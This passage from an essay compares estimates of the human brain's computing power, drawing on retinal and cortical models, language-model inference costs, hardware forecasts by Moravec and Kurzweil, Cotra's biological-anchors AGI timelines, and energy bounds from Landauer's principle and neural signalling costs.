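|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^9 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues | 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 10^18 to 10^19 |
| Batty and colleagues | 10^14 | 10^17 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

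The estimates in the table span eight orders of magnitude, more than those from the counting method. Carlsmith takes the two neural networks as weak evidence for figures above his own range. The networks' designers wanted accuracy and had little reason to keep them small, so nobody knows how small an adequate network could be. The networks also serve a different purpose from Moravec's program, since they must reproduce the timing of a cell's spikes, whereas a robot needs only the information the spikes carry.

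EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that names the main object in a photograph, uses about 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images per second. That is half of what the salamander model needs for its 50 × 50 pixels, even though the classifier starts from a colour image of roughly 224 × 224 pixels and identifies the object in it. To do this, the classifier must also do some of the retina's work, such as finding edges.

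More recent research supports the view that Moravec's account was too simple, but it does not show that the more computationally demanding models are necessary. According to the review *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), deep networks are now the most successful models of the retina, and moving natural scenes seem to require at least three layers. That does not establish how wide each layer must be. The 2025 reconstruction of the salamander network also gives reason not to read much into one design. Its first version, built from the published description, scored lower than the original, and the researchers had to adjust the architecture and the training before the scores came close.

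### From the retina to the cortex

Even an exact figure for the retina might not extrapolate well to the rest of the brain. The retina probably changes less with experience than the cortex. Its signals run mostly one way, while cortical neurons have more connections and feed signals back to one another. The retina also has to be thin and transparent enough for light to pass through. Moravec replied that vision is so important to survival that evolution has probably packed more computing into the retina than into average brain tissue, in which case scaling up from the retina would overestimate the brain's computation. Several retina specialists whom Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to the extrapolation. One of them, Markus Meister, did not think the retina was particularly simple compared with other circuits.

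The visual cortex allows a more direct test, since image classifiers seem to perform some of the same tasks. Their internal activity also resembles that of the cortex. Santiago Cadena and colleagues (2019) used the internal activity of a network trained only to classify images to predict spikes in the primary visual cortex of monkeys. Their predictions explained 51.6% of the explainable variation, slightly more than the 49.8% explained by a network they had trained on the neural recordings themselves. Other researchers used a network to design images that made neurons in a later visual area fire faster than natural images do.

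But classifying images is a small part of what the visual cortex does. In mice, neurons in the primary visual cortex also respond to the animal's own movements and to where it believes it is in a virtual maze. Cadena and colleagues recorded 307 neurons in monkeys, and the image on the screen accounted for more than 15% of the variation in activity in only about half of them. Classifiers also fall short of people at classifying images. They usually choose among 1,000 categories, while people may know more than 10,000. In one test with objects in unfamiliar positions and settings, the classifiers' accuracy dropped by about 40 to 45 percentage points.

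No one can say what fraction of the brain a classifier replaces, but we can calculate how small that fraction would have to be for the whole brain to need more than 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's counting range. EfficientNet-B2 uses 10^10 FLOP/s, so it would have to do the work of less than one ten-millionth of the brain, or about 8,600 neurons. If a human-like classifier had to be a thousand times as large, the limit would rise to 8.6 million neurons, or one ten-thousandth of the brain. Fractions that small are hard to believe, though not impossible. Carlsmith similarly concludes that the visual cortex provides weak evidence that his counting range is not much too low.

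### Language models

Language models extend the method to abilities that once seemed to need most of a human brain. The computation needed to run them is easy to estimate. For each token, a model does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter it uses, or about 2 FLOP per parameter, the rule that *ScAn-Bench* (2026) applies. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count. For example, *UberWeb* (2026) lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active.

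A model with 49 billion active parameters uses about 10^11 FLOP per token. At 100 tokens per second, it needs about 10^13 FLOP/s, which is 1% of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain and 0.05% of Kurzweil's.

This count leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the omission is negligible for short texts. Attention takes as much computation as the model's feed-forward layers, which hold most of its parameters, when the number of tokens in the text is about three times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). For a width of 8,000, that happens at about 24,000 tokens.

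For ordinary requests, reading the prompt takes more computation than writing the reply. A model processes every token it reads as well as every token it writes, so *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) counts both. In late 2025, the average request on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, had about 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 of reply. The 49-billion-parameter model would use 6 × 10^14 FLOP on such a request. If the reply takes six seconds, the average rate is 10^14 FLOP/s, ten times the rate for writing alone. Servers can reduce this computation by storing the results for text they have already processed.

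The developers of the leading models do not publish their sizes, so these calculations may not apply to the most capable systems. This uncertainty matters less than it might seem, because the computation required grows only in proportion to the number of active parameters. A model with a trillion active parameters would need 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s to write 100 tokens per second, which is still a fifth of Carlsmith's central figure.

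The comparison is further complicated because many current models write many intermediate steps before they answer. If the 49-billion-parameter model writes 100,000 tokens to solve a problem, at 100 tokens per second, it takes almost 17 minutes and uses 10^16 FLOP. A person who solved the same problem in one minute, with a brain that performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, would have used 6 × 10^16 FLOP. The machine's rate is a hundredth of the brain's, but its total for the task is a sixth. To finish in a minute as well, the machine would have to run at 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s. A fair comparison therefore has to fix both the time allowed for the task and the quality of the result.

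These figures show that 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s is enough for any task that such a model does as well and as quickly as a skilled person. This is stronger evidence than any count of synapses, since the program exists and runs. The estimate is harder to extend to everything a brain does. A model that solves hard mathematical problems can still fail at a routine job that any office worker would finish. It usually doesn't learn from one day's work for the next, because its parameters stay fixed while it runs, and it has no body to control. But it covers more languages and subjects than any one person knows, so part of its size supports abilities that no human brain has.

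The scaling step also fails, because no identifiable part of the brain does what a language model does. The estimate for the whole brain would be 10^14 FLOP/s if the model corresponded to a tenth of the brain, and 10^16 if it corresponded to a thousandth. Both figures fall within Carlsmith's range, which is reassuring, but the fractions are guesses.

Perhaps for this reason, recent work still starts from Carlsmith's figure rather than from the computation needed to run models. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses his 10^15 FLOP/s as its human benchmark. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses it to set how much computation the hardest tasks require. It converts 10^15 FLOP/s to 3 × 10^22 FLOP per year, then raises this to 10^24 on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. That is about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, close to Kurzweil's old number. Carlsmith's figure already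 assumes that someone has found a program that can match the brain with 10^15 FLOP/s, so the adjustment makes sense only as a doubt that such a program will be found.

### How the hardware forecasts turned out

Moravec and Kurzweil both used their estimates to predict when a cheap computer would match a brain. By 2004 Moravec had predicted a $10,000 machine "by about 2020 or 2030", based on his figure of 10^13 operations per second, and a $1,000 machine by about 2030, based on 10^14. Kurzweil's estimate was larger, at 2 × 10^16, and he expected a $1,000 computer to reach it around 2023.

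Moravec's forecasts held up well. In 2020 an NVIDIA V100 accelerator cost about $10,000 and could do about 10^14 FLOP/s, ten times what his earlier forecast required. Hardware also reached his later target early. In January 2025 NVIDIA launched the GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card for games, at $999. Its peak with 16-bit numbers is between 10^14 and 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. This comparison slightly overstates the card's performance, because the card reaches that rate only on the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, while Moravec had general-purpose instructions in mind. The price also excludes the rest of the computer.

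The machine Kurzweil predicted did not arrive by his date. With 4-bit numbers, the same card peaks at about 9 × 10^14 operations per second, not counting any speedup from skipping zeros. That is 22 times too slow, two years after his date. At the pace he assumed, one doubling per year, closing the gap would take another four and a half years. Kurzweil said that his figures after 2000 refer to neural network calculations, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. Using 4-bit arithmetic already gives him the benefit of that assumption.

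Both men's forecasts look worse for memory than for speed. Moravec had noticed that useful computers tend to have about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, and he found the same ratio in the brain, counting 10^14 synapses of one byte each. Accelerators have much less memory relative to their speed. The RTX 5080 matches Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, but its 16 gigabytes are about one six-thousandth of his estimate of the brain's memory.

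His forecast for robots shows that the date when hardware reaches a given speed is a poor guide to when machines will have the matching abilities. In 2000 he suggested that by 2010 there might be "universal robots" that could do almost any simple chore. They would run at 5,000 MIPS, which he estimated was about the power of a lizard's brain. Personal computers passed 5,000 MIPS well before 2010, but nobody was selling such a robot by then.

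A forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly all the work people do, will become affordable can depend mainly on the brain estimate it uses. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15. They allowed for an error of a factor of 10,000 in either direction and expected hardware to improve by no more than about a factor of 100 in 15 years. They then gave a 16% chance that AGI would cost less than $25 per hour to run by 2043. Using Carlsmith's figure with the rest of their reasoning would make that chance much higher.

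### Training compute and biological anchors

A machine with enough computing power to run a human-level program still needs the program, and training one takes far more computing than running it. During training, a model processes each token and then works backwards to determine how each parameter should change. The second step takes about twice as much computing as the first, so the total is about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. *UberWeb* reports that Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens. With 13 billion active parameters, the model took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. One copy writing 100 tokens per second would need 16,000 years to use that much computing.

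Training Trinity Large took as much computation as a brain would do in 42 years at Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s. If one human lifetime of computation were enough to train a machine to human level, a model like Trinity Large should already have the abilities of a middle-aged adult. It doesn't, so either the brain learns more from each operation, or evolution did much of the training before birth, or Carlsmith's figure is too low.

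Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, took up this problem in 2020 in a long report on "biological anchors". She wanted to know when anyone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her method had three parts:

1. Estimate the total FLOP needed for training, using several comparisons with biology. The anchors included the computing a person's brain does while growing up, the computing done by all animals' nervous systems in the course of evolution, and the cost of training a neural network that uses about as much computing as a brain.
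2. Project how fast the available computing will grow, from spending and the price of hardware.
3. Project how fast better algorithms will reduce the amount of computing needed.

The anchors based on a brain-sized network depended heavily on the time horizon, roughly how long the model must work on something before anyone can tell whether it did well. If each training example lasts an hour rather than a second, training on the same number of examples takes 3,600 times as much computation. Cotra considered horizons from seconds to years and combined all the anchors in a weighted average. *Biological Anchors* (2022), a summary of the report by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

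Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He credits Cotra with seeing that progress would come from ever larger amounts of computing, but considers her median date about twenty years too late. Most of the error came from the third part of her method, where she assumed that "effective compute" would grow about 3.6-fold per year. Effective compute is the amount of computing available multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In 2025, John Crox compared her assumptions with data from the research group Epoch and found growth of 10.7-fold per year, about 3.6-fold from computing and 3.0-fold from algorithms.

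Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% per year. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months, and assumed that progress toward transformative AI would be slower. Alexander thinks her estimate was wrong because researchers had by then found the easy improvements for that old task, while the frontier had much more room for improvement. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part.

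Alexander describes the model as having about twelve orders of magnitude to cross. Crossing them takes almost 22 years at 3.6-fold growth per year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the brain's FLOP/s shifts the date by 1.8 years at the slower rate and by one year at the faster rate, so Kurzweil was right that such errors matter little for dates while growth stays this fast. An error of five orders of magnitude, the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and that of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, would still shift the date by five to nine years.

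Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn of dangers from advanced AI, had rejected the approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). It is largely a series of imaginary conversations. In the first, Moravec predicts in 1988 that strong AI will arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky saw no reason why a machine should need the same amount of computing as a brain, a lifetime or evolution, since it would use its computing differently. He also expected someone to discover a new method that made the calculation irrelevant, much as people could buy a working airplane in 1920 but not at any price in 1900. For both reasons he thought AI would come sooner than Cotra's median.

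Cotra's defenders replied that she had meant to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. They argued that if a known method would work by the 2050s with enough computing, unforeseen discoveries could only bring the date forward. This explains why her median could be useful even if none of the anchors was the true requirement. It is less convincing as a defence of her estimate of a 10% chance by 2031, which was a claim about early dates as well as late ones. Yudkowsky had anticipated the reply in his dialogue and objected that a bound known to be too late is a poor estimate.

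Both positions have since proved partly right. Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were probably too late, but Alexander finds no new method of the kind Yudkowsky expected, and progress has mostly followed the smooth trends that Cotra relied on. Alexander also argues that the disputed anchors did little harm. Current systems complete tasks that take people hours and are still not AGI, so a horizon of seconds was too short, while a horizon of years was probably too long. The high and low anchors roughly cancelled out, and a model that keeps only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date. Alexander admits that this may have been luck.

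Crox put the corrected growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which accounts for AI speeding up AI research, and the median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander treats the result's agreement with current expectations as evidence for the model. This is weak evidence, because many forecasters look at the same trends in computing and the 2030 forecast cannot be tested yet.

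## Bounds on brain computation from energy and communication

Counting synapses and scaling up from tasks can both suggest how much computing would be enough to match a brain, but neither method rules out that the brain does vastly more. The brain's energy supply may rule this out, because any computer that erases information must give off heat and the brain runs on only about 20 watts. Carlsmith calls this approach the limit method and bases his upper figure of 10^21 FLOP/s partly on it.

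### Why erasing a bit releases heat

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum heat in 1961. His principle follows from the relation between entropy, energy and temperature. A system's entropy is the logarithm of the number of microscopic states it could be in, multiplied by Boltzmann's constant k, which is 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Adding energy usually makes more states possible. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, gives the example of a gas. Without any energy, its molecules would all lie on the floor, and as they gain energy they can bounce around in many more arrangements. Temperature is the energy it takes to raise entropy by one unit.

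Erasing a memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1 means setting it to 0, whatever it held before.

1. Before the erasure, the cell could be in twice as many states as afterwards, so its entropy falls by k ln 2.
2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2.
3. At temperature T, that takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, which enters the surroundings as heat.

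The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin, so the minimum is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, rules out two ways to avoid this minimum in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020). Parts of the brain that store no information can absorb only a finite amount of entropy, so a brain that keeps working must eventually release entropy to its surroundings. Cold air outside the head doesn't lower the minimum, because the entropy has to leave through the blood and the skull, which are warm.

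Landauer's formula covers only the simplest case, with two equally likely states and surroundings at a single temperature. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute explains in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020) that physicists have since generalized it, so that the minimum heat released depends on how much the entropy drops. A cell that holds a 0 ninety-nine times in a hundred has only 0.08 bits of entropy, and resetting it could release about a twelfth as much heat as resetting a cell equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. Strictly speaking, the brain's power limits how many bits of entropy it can remove, not how many times it can reset something.

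### The ceiling in FLOP/s

Dividing 20 watts by 3 × 10^-21 joules gives about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second, assuming the brain spends all its energy erasing bits. By loose estimates, about 40% of the brain's energy goes to upkeep such as making proteins and fats, which would lower the figure to 4 × 10^21.

To convert bit erasures into FLOPs, Carlsmith also has to assume that the brain's smallest useful operation erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce what that operation contributes. If both assumptions hold, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. A higher minimum energy per operation would lower this upper bound.

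| Assumed minimum cost of one operation | Ceiling, FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| One erased bit | 7 × 10^21 |
| Eight erased bits: two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out | 9 × 10^20 |
| One molecule of ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, which releases about 25 kT | 2 × 10^20 |
| About 500 erased bits, as in an efficient digital circuit for 8-bit multiplication | 10^19 |

These figures are upper limits on the brain's computation, not estimates of it. Kaplan compares the method to capping the number of fraudulent votes in an American presidential election at the population of the world. He thinks the true amount of computation is almost certainly many orders of magnitude lower. Riedel also expects it to be much lower, because most of what goes on inside a cell produces entropy without computing anything.

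Even so, the ceiling is below Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for detailed simulations, which run from 10^25 FLOP/s for metabolism to 10^43 for single molecules. The brain cannot be performing that many operations if each one erases a bit. Kaplan considers this a useful reply to the claim that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes.

The energy budget also makes some figures below the ceiling look doubtful. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. At 20 watts, the brain would have the energy of about two ATP molecules for each FLOP at the low end of that range and a fifth of one at the high end. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP, which would lower the ceiling to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

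### Whether the brain has to erase bits

In theory, a computation needs to erase almost no information. An addition that keeps one of its inputs along with the sum loses nothing, because subtracting that input from the sum recovers the other. Computer scientists call such steps logically reversible and can convert any program into them. According to Riedel, one method that Charles Bennett published in 1989 makes a large computation at worst two or three times slower. A brain that worked this way could perform far more operations than it erased bits. As Carlsmith points out, a limit on erasures therefore limits the number of operations only if the operations erase bits.

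Riedel nevertheless expects the brain to erase a lot of information, because perception consists largely of discarding it. When a rock flies towards someone's head, trillions of photons bounce off it towards the eye, and the brain has to reduce them to a decision to dodge left or right. Kaplan expects about one erasure per operation, because computers seldom do many complicated things with a bit before erasing it. Christiano was less willing to treat erasure as the normal case, arguing that brains might have relied on reversible mechanisms from the start if evolution had found useful ones.

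Wolpert doubts that reversible steps would save energy in any machine that is used more than once, because before each new run it has to erase its old input and everything it stored so that it could run backwards. Riedel replies that in most interesting computations the inputs and outputs are tiny compared with the intermediate results, which a reversible machine can undo without erasing them.

A logically reversible process can still waste energy, so the brain's energy use depends on its physical machinery as well as its logic. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers at Sandia National Laboratories, sees no sign of anything like them in biology. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020), he points out that neurons dissipate a lot of energy by releasing chemicals and driving ions across membranes, and that they rely on diffusion, which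 cannot use inertia to carry a signal with little energy loss. A typical spike in the cortex dissipates 10^10 to 10^11 kT, according to figures Carlsmith collects, and Wolpert notes that all this machinery moves a single bit along an axon.

Some biological processes are much closer to the limit. Wolpert helped study ribosomes, which assemble proteins from genetic instructions. He puts their energy use at around a hundred times the Landauer minimum, while the published paper puts it at only about ten times. Both figures show that evolution can produce very efficient molecular computing, but they don't show that thought uses it, and Wolpert expects neurons to be much less efficient. Frank thinks chemical reactions close to equilibrium could also play some part in cognition while dissipating less than kT per operation. There is no evidence for such reactions and none that rules them out, but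 he would expect them to have only a small effect on the computing needed to simulate the brain.

Carlsmith finds the evidence that the brain's machinery is wasteful more convincing than the arguments about logic, which weakens the role of Landauer's principle in his conclusion. If he is confident because neurons use far more than kT ln 2 for anything useful, there is no special reason to base the ceiling on kT ln 2. He still thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and he suspects that 10^20 FLOP/s is more than enough.

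### What the ceiling means for a digital copy

The second assumption, that one FLOP can stand in for one of the brain's operations, could fail even if the brain erases bits at every step. Physical processes can produce some results almost directly that a digital computer has to calculate. Two electric currents that meet in a wire add together. According to Sarpeshkar, multiplying two currents takes 4 to 8 transistors in an analog circuit, while an 8-bit digital multiplication takes about 3,000. Wolpert warns that the brain's chemistry may likewise perform operations directly that would be hard to simulate in silicon.

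The ceiling therefore doesn't contradict Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10^25 FLOP/s for simulating metabolism. It limits the computation the brain performs, and a simulation may have to do much more to track the same chemistry. Riedel accepts the step from erasures to FLOP/s provided that a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation with modest extra work. He thinks there is a small chance that it can't, which he would find fairly shocking.

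Wolpert also questions the number of erasures. The brain constantly takes in new information and runs many computations at once, while its total entropy stays roughly steady, so it isn't obvious which drops in entropy to count. He accepts the calculation as a rough first bound, suitable for a popular science magazine but not for a physics journal. A rigorous version would be a large research project.

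### Merkle's estimate from nerve impulses

A much lower figure results from using the energy of an actual nerve signal in place of the theoretical minimum. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, did this for axons with a sheath of myelin, a fatty insulator. The sheath has a gap about every millimetre, and an impulse jumps from gap to gap. Merkle took one such jump as his unit and calculated its energy as follows:

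1. The membrane stores charge like a capacitor. A small gap has a capacitance of about 3 × 10^-13 farads, and the insulated stretch beside it has twice as much, for a total of 9 × 10^-13.
2. A passing impulse discharges this capacitor from an effective 0.11 volts, and the cell then recharges it.
3. The energy is half the capacitance times the voltage squared, or about 5 × 10^-15 joules.

He put the brain's power consumption at 25 watts and rounded the useful part down to 10. Dividing 10 watts by 5 × 10^-15 joules per jump gives at most 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

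This is 3.4 million times lower than the Landauer ceiling. A factor of two comes from using 10 watts instead of 20, and the rest from the energy of a jump, which is 1.7 million times the minimum for erasing a bit. But the lower figure requires the stronger assumption that computing depends on impulses, because Merkle's total limits only how far impulses can travel. It doesn't limit any work that a neuron does internally without sending an impulse. Kaplan thinks that most of the brain's computation probably shows up as information passing between neurons. He finds large amounts of hidden computation inside neurons implausible because neurons differ so little between simple and complex animals.

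Merkle then converted jumps into synaptic events. A person recognizes an image in about 100 milliseconds, which leaves time for at most 100 synapses in a row at a millisecond each. The signal travels about 100 millimetres in that time, so he allowed one synapse per millimetre and counted each jump as one synaptic event. This is the weakest step, because his hundred synapses lie in sequence on a single path, but each neuron along the path also sends its spike through side branches to thousands of other synapses.

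Lennie's later figures provide a check that avoids this step. He estimated that a cortical spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules in total, or about 2.6 × 10^-10 joules. At that rate, 20 watts could support at most 8 × 10^10 spikes per second. With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, this gives roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic events per second, so Merkle's total was about right or somewhat high. Neither calculation limits how much computation each synaptic event could represent.

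Merkle concluded that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second. He also expected desktop computers eventually to reach 10^25 gate operations per second, which by his estimate would match a billion to a trillion human brains. If every gate operation erased one bit at room temperature, Landauer's principle implies that such a computer would give off at least 29 kilowatts of heat, so a desktop version would have to avoid most of those erasures.

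### Comparing communication instead of computation

Signals between neurons are easier to count than operations inside them, and large computers often spend more time moving data than calculating. *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, therefore compares brains and computers by how many messages they pass. Its unit, traversed edges per second (TEPS), is the score used in Graph500, a ranking of supercomputers. The Graph500 test uses a large random graph, a network of points joined by lines called edges. Starting from one point, the computer visits all of that point's neighbours, then all of theirs, until it has reached every point it can.

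A brain cannot run this test, but its score can be estimated because its neurons resemble the points and its synapses the edges. If each synaptic event counts as one traversal, the score is the number of synapses times the average firing rate. AI Impacts used 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and rates of about 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, and got 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. A count of synaptic events uses the same inputs, so an error in the firing rate would affect both methods equally.

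The best supercomputer of 2014 scored 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, near the bottom of the brain's range. NVIDIA has since announced a record of 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS, well inside that range, using 8,192 of its H100 GPUs. The graph in that run had 35 trillion edges, at most a fifth as many as the brain has synapses. But a random graph is probably harder to search than a network with mostly local connections, which would make simulating a brain easier than the benchmark in that respect.

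AI Impacts treats the brain's score as a lower bound on the communication needed by a machine that simulates every spike. The bound leaves out signals within neurons, and a machine that reaches the same results by another method might need less communication. The record makes it hard to argue that the number of messages alone puts such a simulation out of reach, though setting the record took thousands of GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, matching the brain's range would take about 360 to 13,000 H100s. By contrast, a single H100 reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, which is Carlsmith's central estimate for the whole brain.

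Converting TEPS to FLOP/s requires the bolder assumption that brains balance communication and computation as computers do. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* uses eight supercomputers that had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS. Applying that ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But the ratio varies between machines. NVIDIA's record system had about 20,000 16-bit FLOP/s for every TEPS, which would put the brain at 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP/s. The ratio is higher partly because the arithmetic is less precise and partly because engineers have increased computing capacity faster than communication capacity. Neither change reflects anything about the brain, so the converted figure cannot rule out any of the other estimates.

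Christiano used a similar comparison and got a much lower answer. He allowed about 10 bits per spike and estimated that the brain moves 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. NVIDIA's V100 moves about 10 times the first figure to and from its memory and 300 times the second to other chips. If a designer who is good at moving data is probably about as good at computing, the brain should compute no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s. Much of the disagreement arises because Christiano counts each spike once, while AI Impacts counts it again at each of the thousands of synapses it reaches. The choice of resource also matters. At one byte per synapse, the brain has as much memory as 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, and the same reasoning applied to memory would put its computing thousands of times higher.

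## How close the brain's energy use is to physical limits

Landauer's principle limits how much the brain could compute with 20 watts, but the brain may compute far less than that limit allows. To judge Kurzweil's claim that the brain is inefficient, we need to know how much computation it does with its energy and whether another machine could do more with the same amount.

### Where the power goes

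*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) estimated how rodent neurons divide the energy they spend on signaling. Spikes took 47%. Another 34% went to the currents that glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, sets off in the receiving neuron. Holding neurons at their resting voltage took 13%, and recycling glutamate took 3%. Physiologists have since revised the figure for spikes, and the shares depend strongly on how often neurons fire. In the human cortex, where the average firing rate is low, spikes may take only about an eighth of all the energy the tissue uses.

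A brain working on a task uses only about 5% more energy than a resting one, or one extra watt out of 20. This estimate comes from a review by Jamadar's laboratory of studies that tracked people's glucose use and blood flow, described in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). The full 20 watts is still the fair figure for comparisons with machines, because the brain can't run on the extra watt alone.

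Recordings from the blowfly's retina show that sending one bit across a chemical synapse takes about 10^4 molecules of ATP. Sending it by spikes, or as a graded voltage within a cell, takes 10^6 to 10^7. Each ATP molecule releases about 36 times the Landauer limit, so the synapse uses about 360,000 times the limit per bit, and spikes and graded voltages use 36 million to 360 million times the limit.

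Landauer's limit is the minimum energy for erasing a bit, but these cells were sending bits, which can take more energy for other reasons. In *Physical constraints in intracellular signaling*, Bryant and Machta (2022) calculated the energy needed to send a signal by letting molecules diffuse through a cell. Sending a signal one micrometre between sensors about ten nanometres across takes about 10^4 kT, or 14,000 times the Landauer limit. The gap at a synapse is much narrower than a micrometre, so this is not a minimum for synapses. But it shows that a cell can use far more energy than Landauer's limit without being badly designed, given the physical mechanisms available to it.

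Most of the signaling energy in the human cortex goes to moving information. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separated the energy neurons use to combine their inputs from the energy they use to send the results elsewhere. An earlier draft, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts of ATP for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. The ratio depends on what counts as computation and on many uncertain quantities. The first draft, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), gave a figure for computation twice as large and a ratio a little over 20.

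Levy and Calvert also concluded that a neuron's computation uses about 10^8 times as much energy per bit as the physical minimum. In their first draft, each neuron produces about 7 bits per second. With 2 × 10^10 neurons in the cortex, 0.2 watts comes to 1.4 × 10^-12 joules per bit, or about 5 × 10^8 times the Landauer limit. But this counts only a neuron's output bits, and the neuron adds up some 2,000 inputs for each spike it sends. If the average neuron fires once per second, the later figure of 0.1 watts comes to 2.5 × 10^-15 joules per input, or less than a million times the limit.

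In chips, too, communication takes far more energy than arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives the energy to add two 32-bit numbers as 20 femtojoules (1 femtojoule is 10^-15 joules) and the energy to fetch them from memory as 1.3 million femtojoules.

Dividing a message among many slow channels can save energy. Tasnim, Freitas and Wolpert (2023), in *Entropy production in communication channels*, modeled a receiver that tries to copy the state of a sender. Above a certain information rate, each additional bit takes more energy than the last, so several channels that each carry a little can use less energy than one that carries everything. The blowfly recordings are consistent with this, since weak, low-capacity pathways used less energy per bit. The slowness of the brain's connections, which Kurzweil counted as a defect, may therefore help keep their energy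 use low.

### Operations per joule

The table takes the two ends of Carlsmith's counting range for the brain's computation, along with his central figure, and divides each by 20 watts. It compares the results with the Rubin GPU, which peaks at about 2 × 10^13 operations per joule with 4-bit numbers and 2 × 10^12 with 16-bit numbers. The last column assumes that one FLOP erases eight bits.

| Brain, FLOP/s | Brain, FLOP per joule | Against Rubin, 4-bit | Against Rubin, 16-bit | Factor below the Landauer ceiling |
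|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | Chip 40 times better | Chip 4 times better | 9 × 10^7 |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | Brain 2.5 times better | Brain 25 times better | 9 × 10^5 |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | Brain 250 times better | Brain 2,500 times better | 9 × 10^3 |

Whether the brain is efficient depends on an estimate of how much it computes, which is uncertain by a factor of ten thousand. In the Santa Fe Institute's *For computational devices, talk isn't cheap*, Yadav, who studies the energy used in communication, expresses the common view that the brain is far more efficient than artificial computers. That is true for the middle and upper estimates but false for the lowest, so people who think a machine could match the brain with very little computing must also think that the brain wastes energy.

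The comparison also makes the chip look more efficient than it is in practice, because the chip rarely runs at its peak rate and needs power for cooling and for the rest of the server. At the central estimate, these overheads and the choice of numerical precision affect the comparison about as much as the difference between neurons and silicon does.

All three estimates put the brain far below the Landauer ceiling. The central estimate is almost six orders of magnitude below it, and the highest is nearly four orders below. Any claim that the brain is close to a physical limit must therefore refer to a stricter limit.

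### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, proposed such a limit. He concluded that the brain is "at or within" about one order of magnitude of the best possible energy efficiency for its size, and within a few orders of the best possible at any size. His argument uses the electronvolt (eV), which is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, or about 54 times the Landauer limit at body temperature. It has three steps:

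1. **Reliable bits.** A physical bit needs an energy barrier between its two states, or thermal noise will flip it. The chance of an error falls roughly as exp(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. At 0.02 eV, close to the Landauer limit, the bit is wrong about half the time. At 0.1 eV the error rate is about 1%, and at 1 eV errors are extremely rare. A useful bit therefore needs 0.1 to 1 eV.
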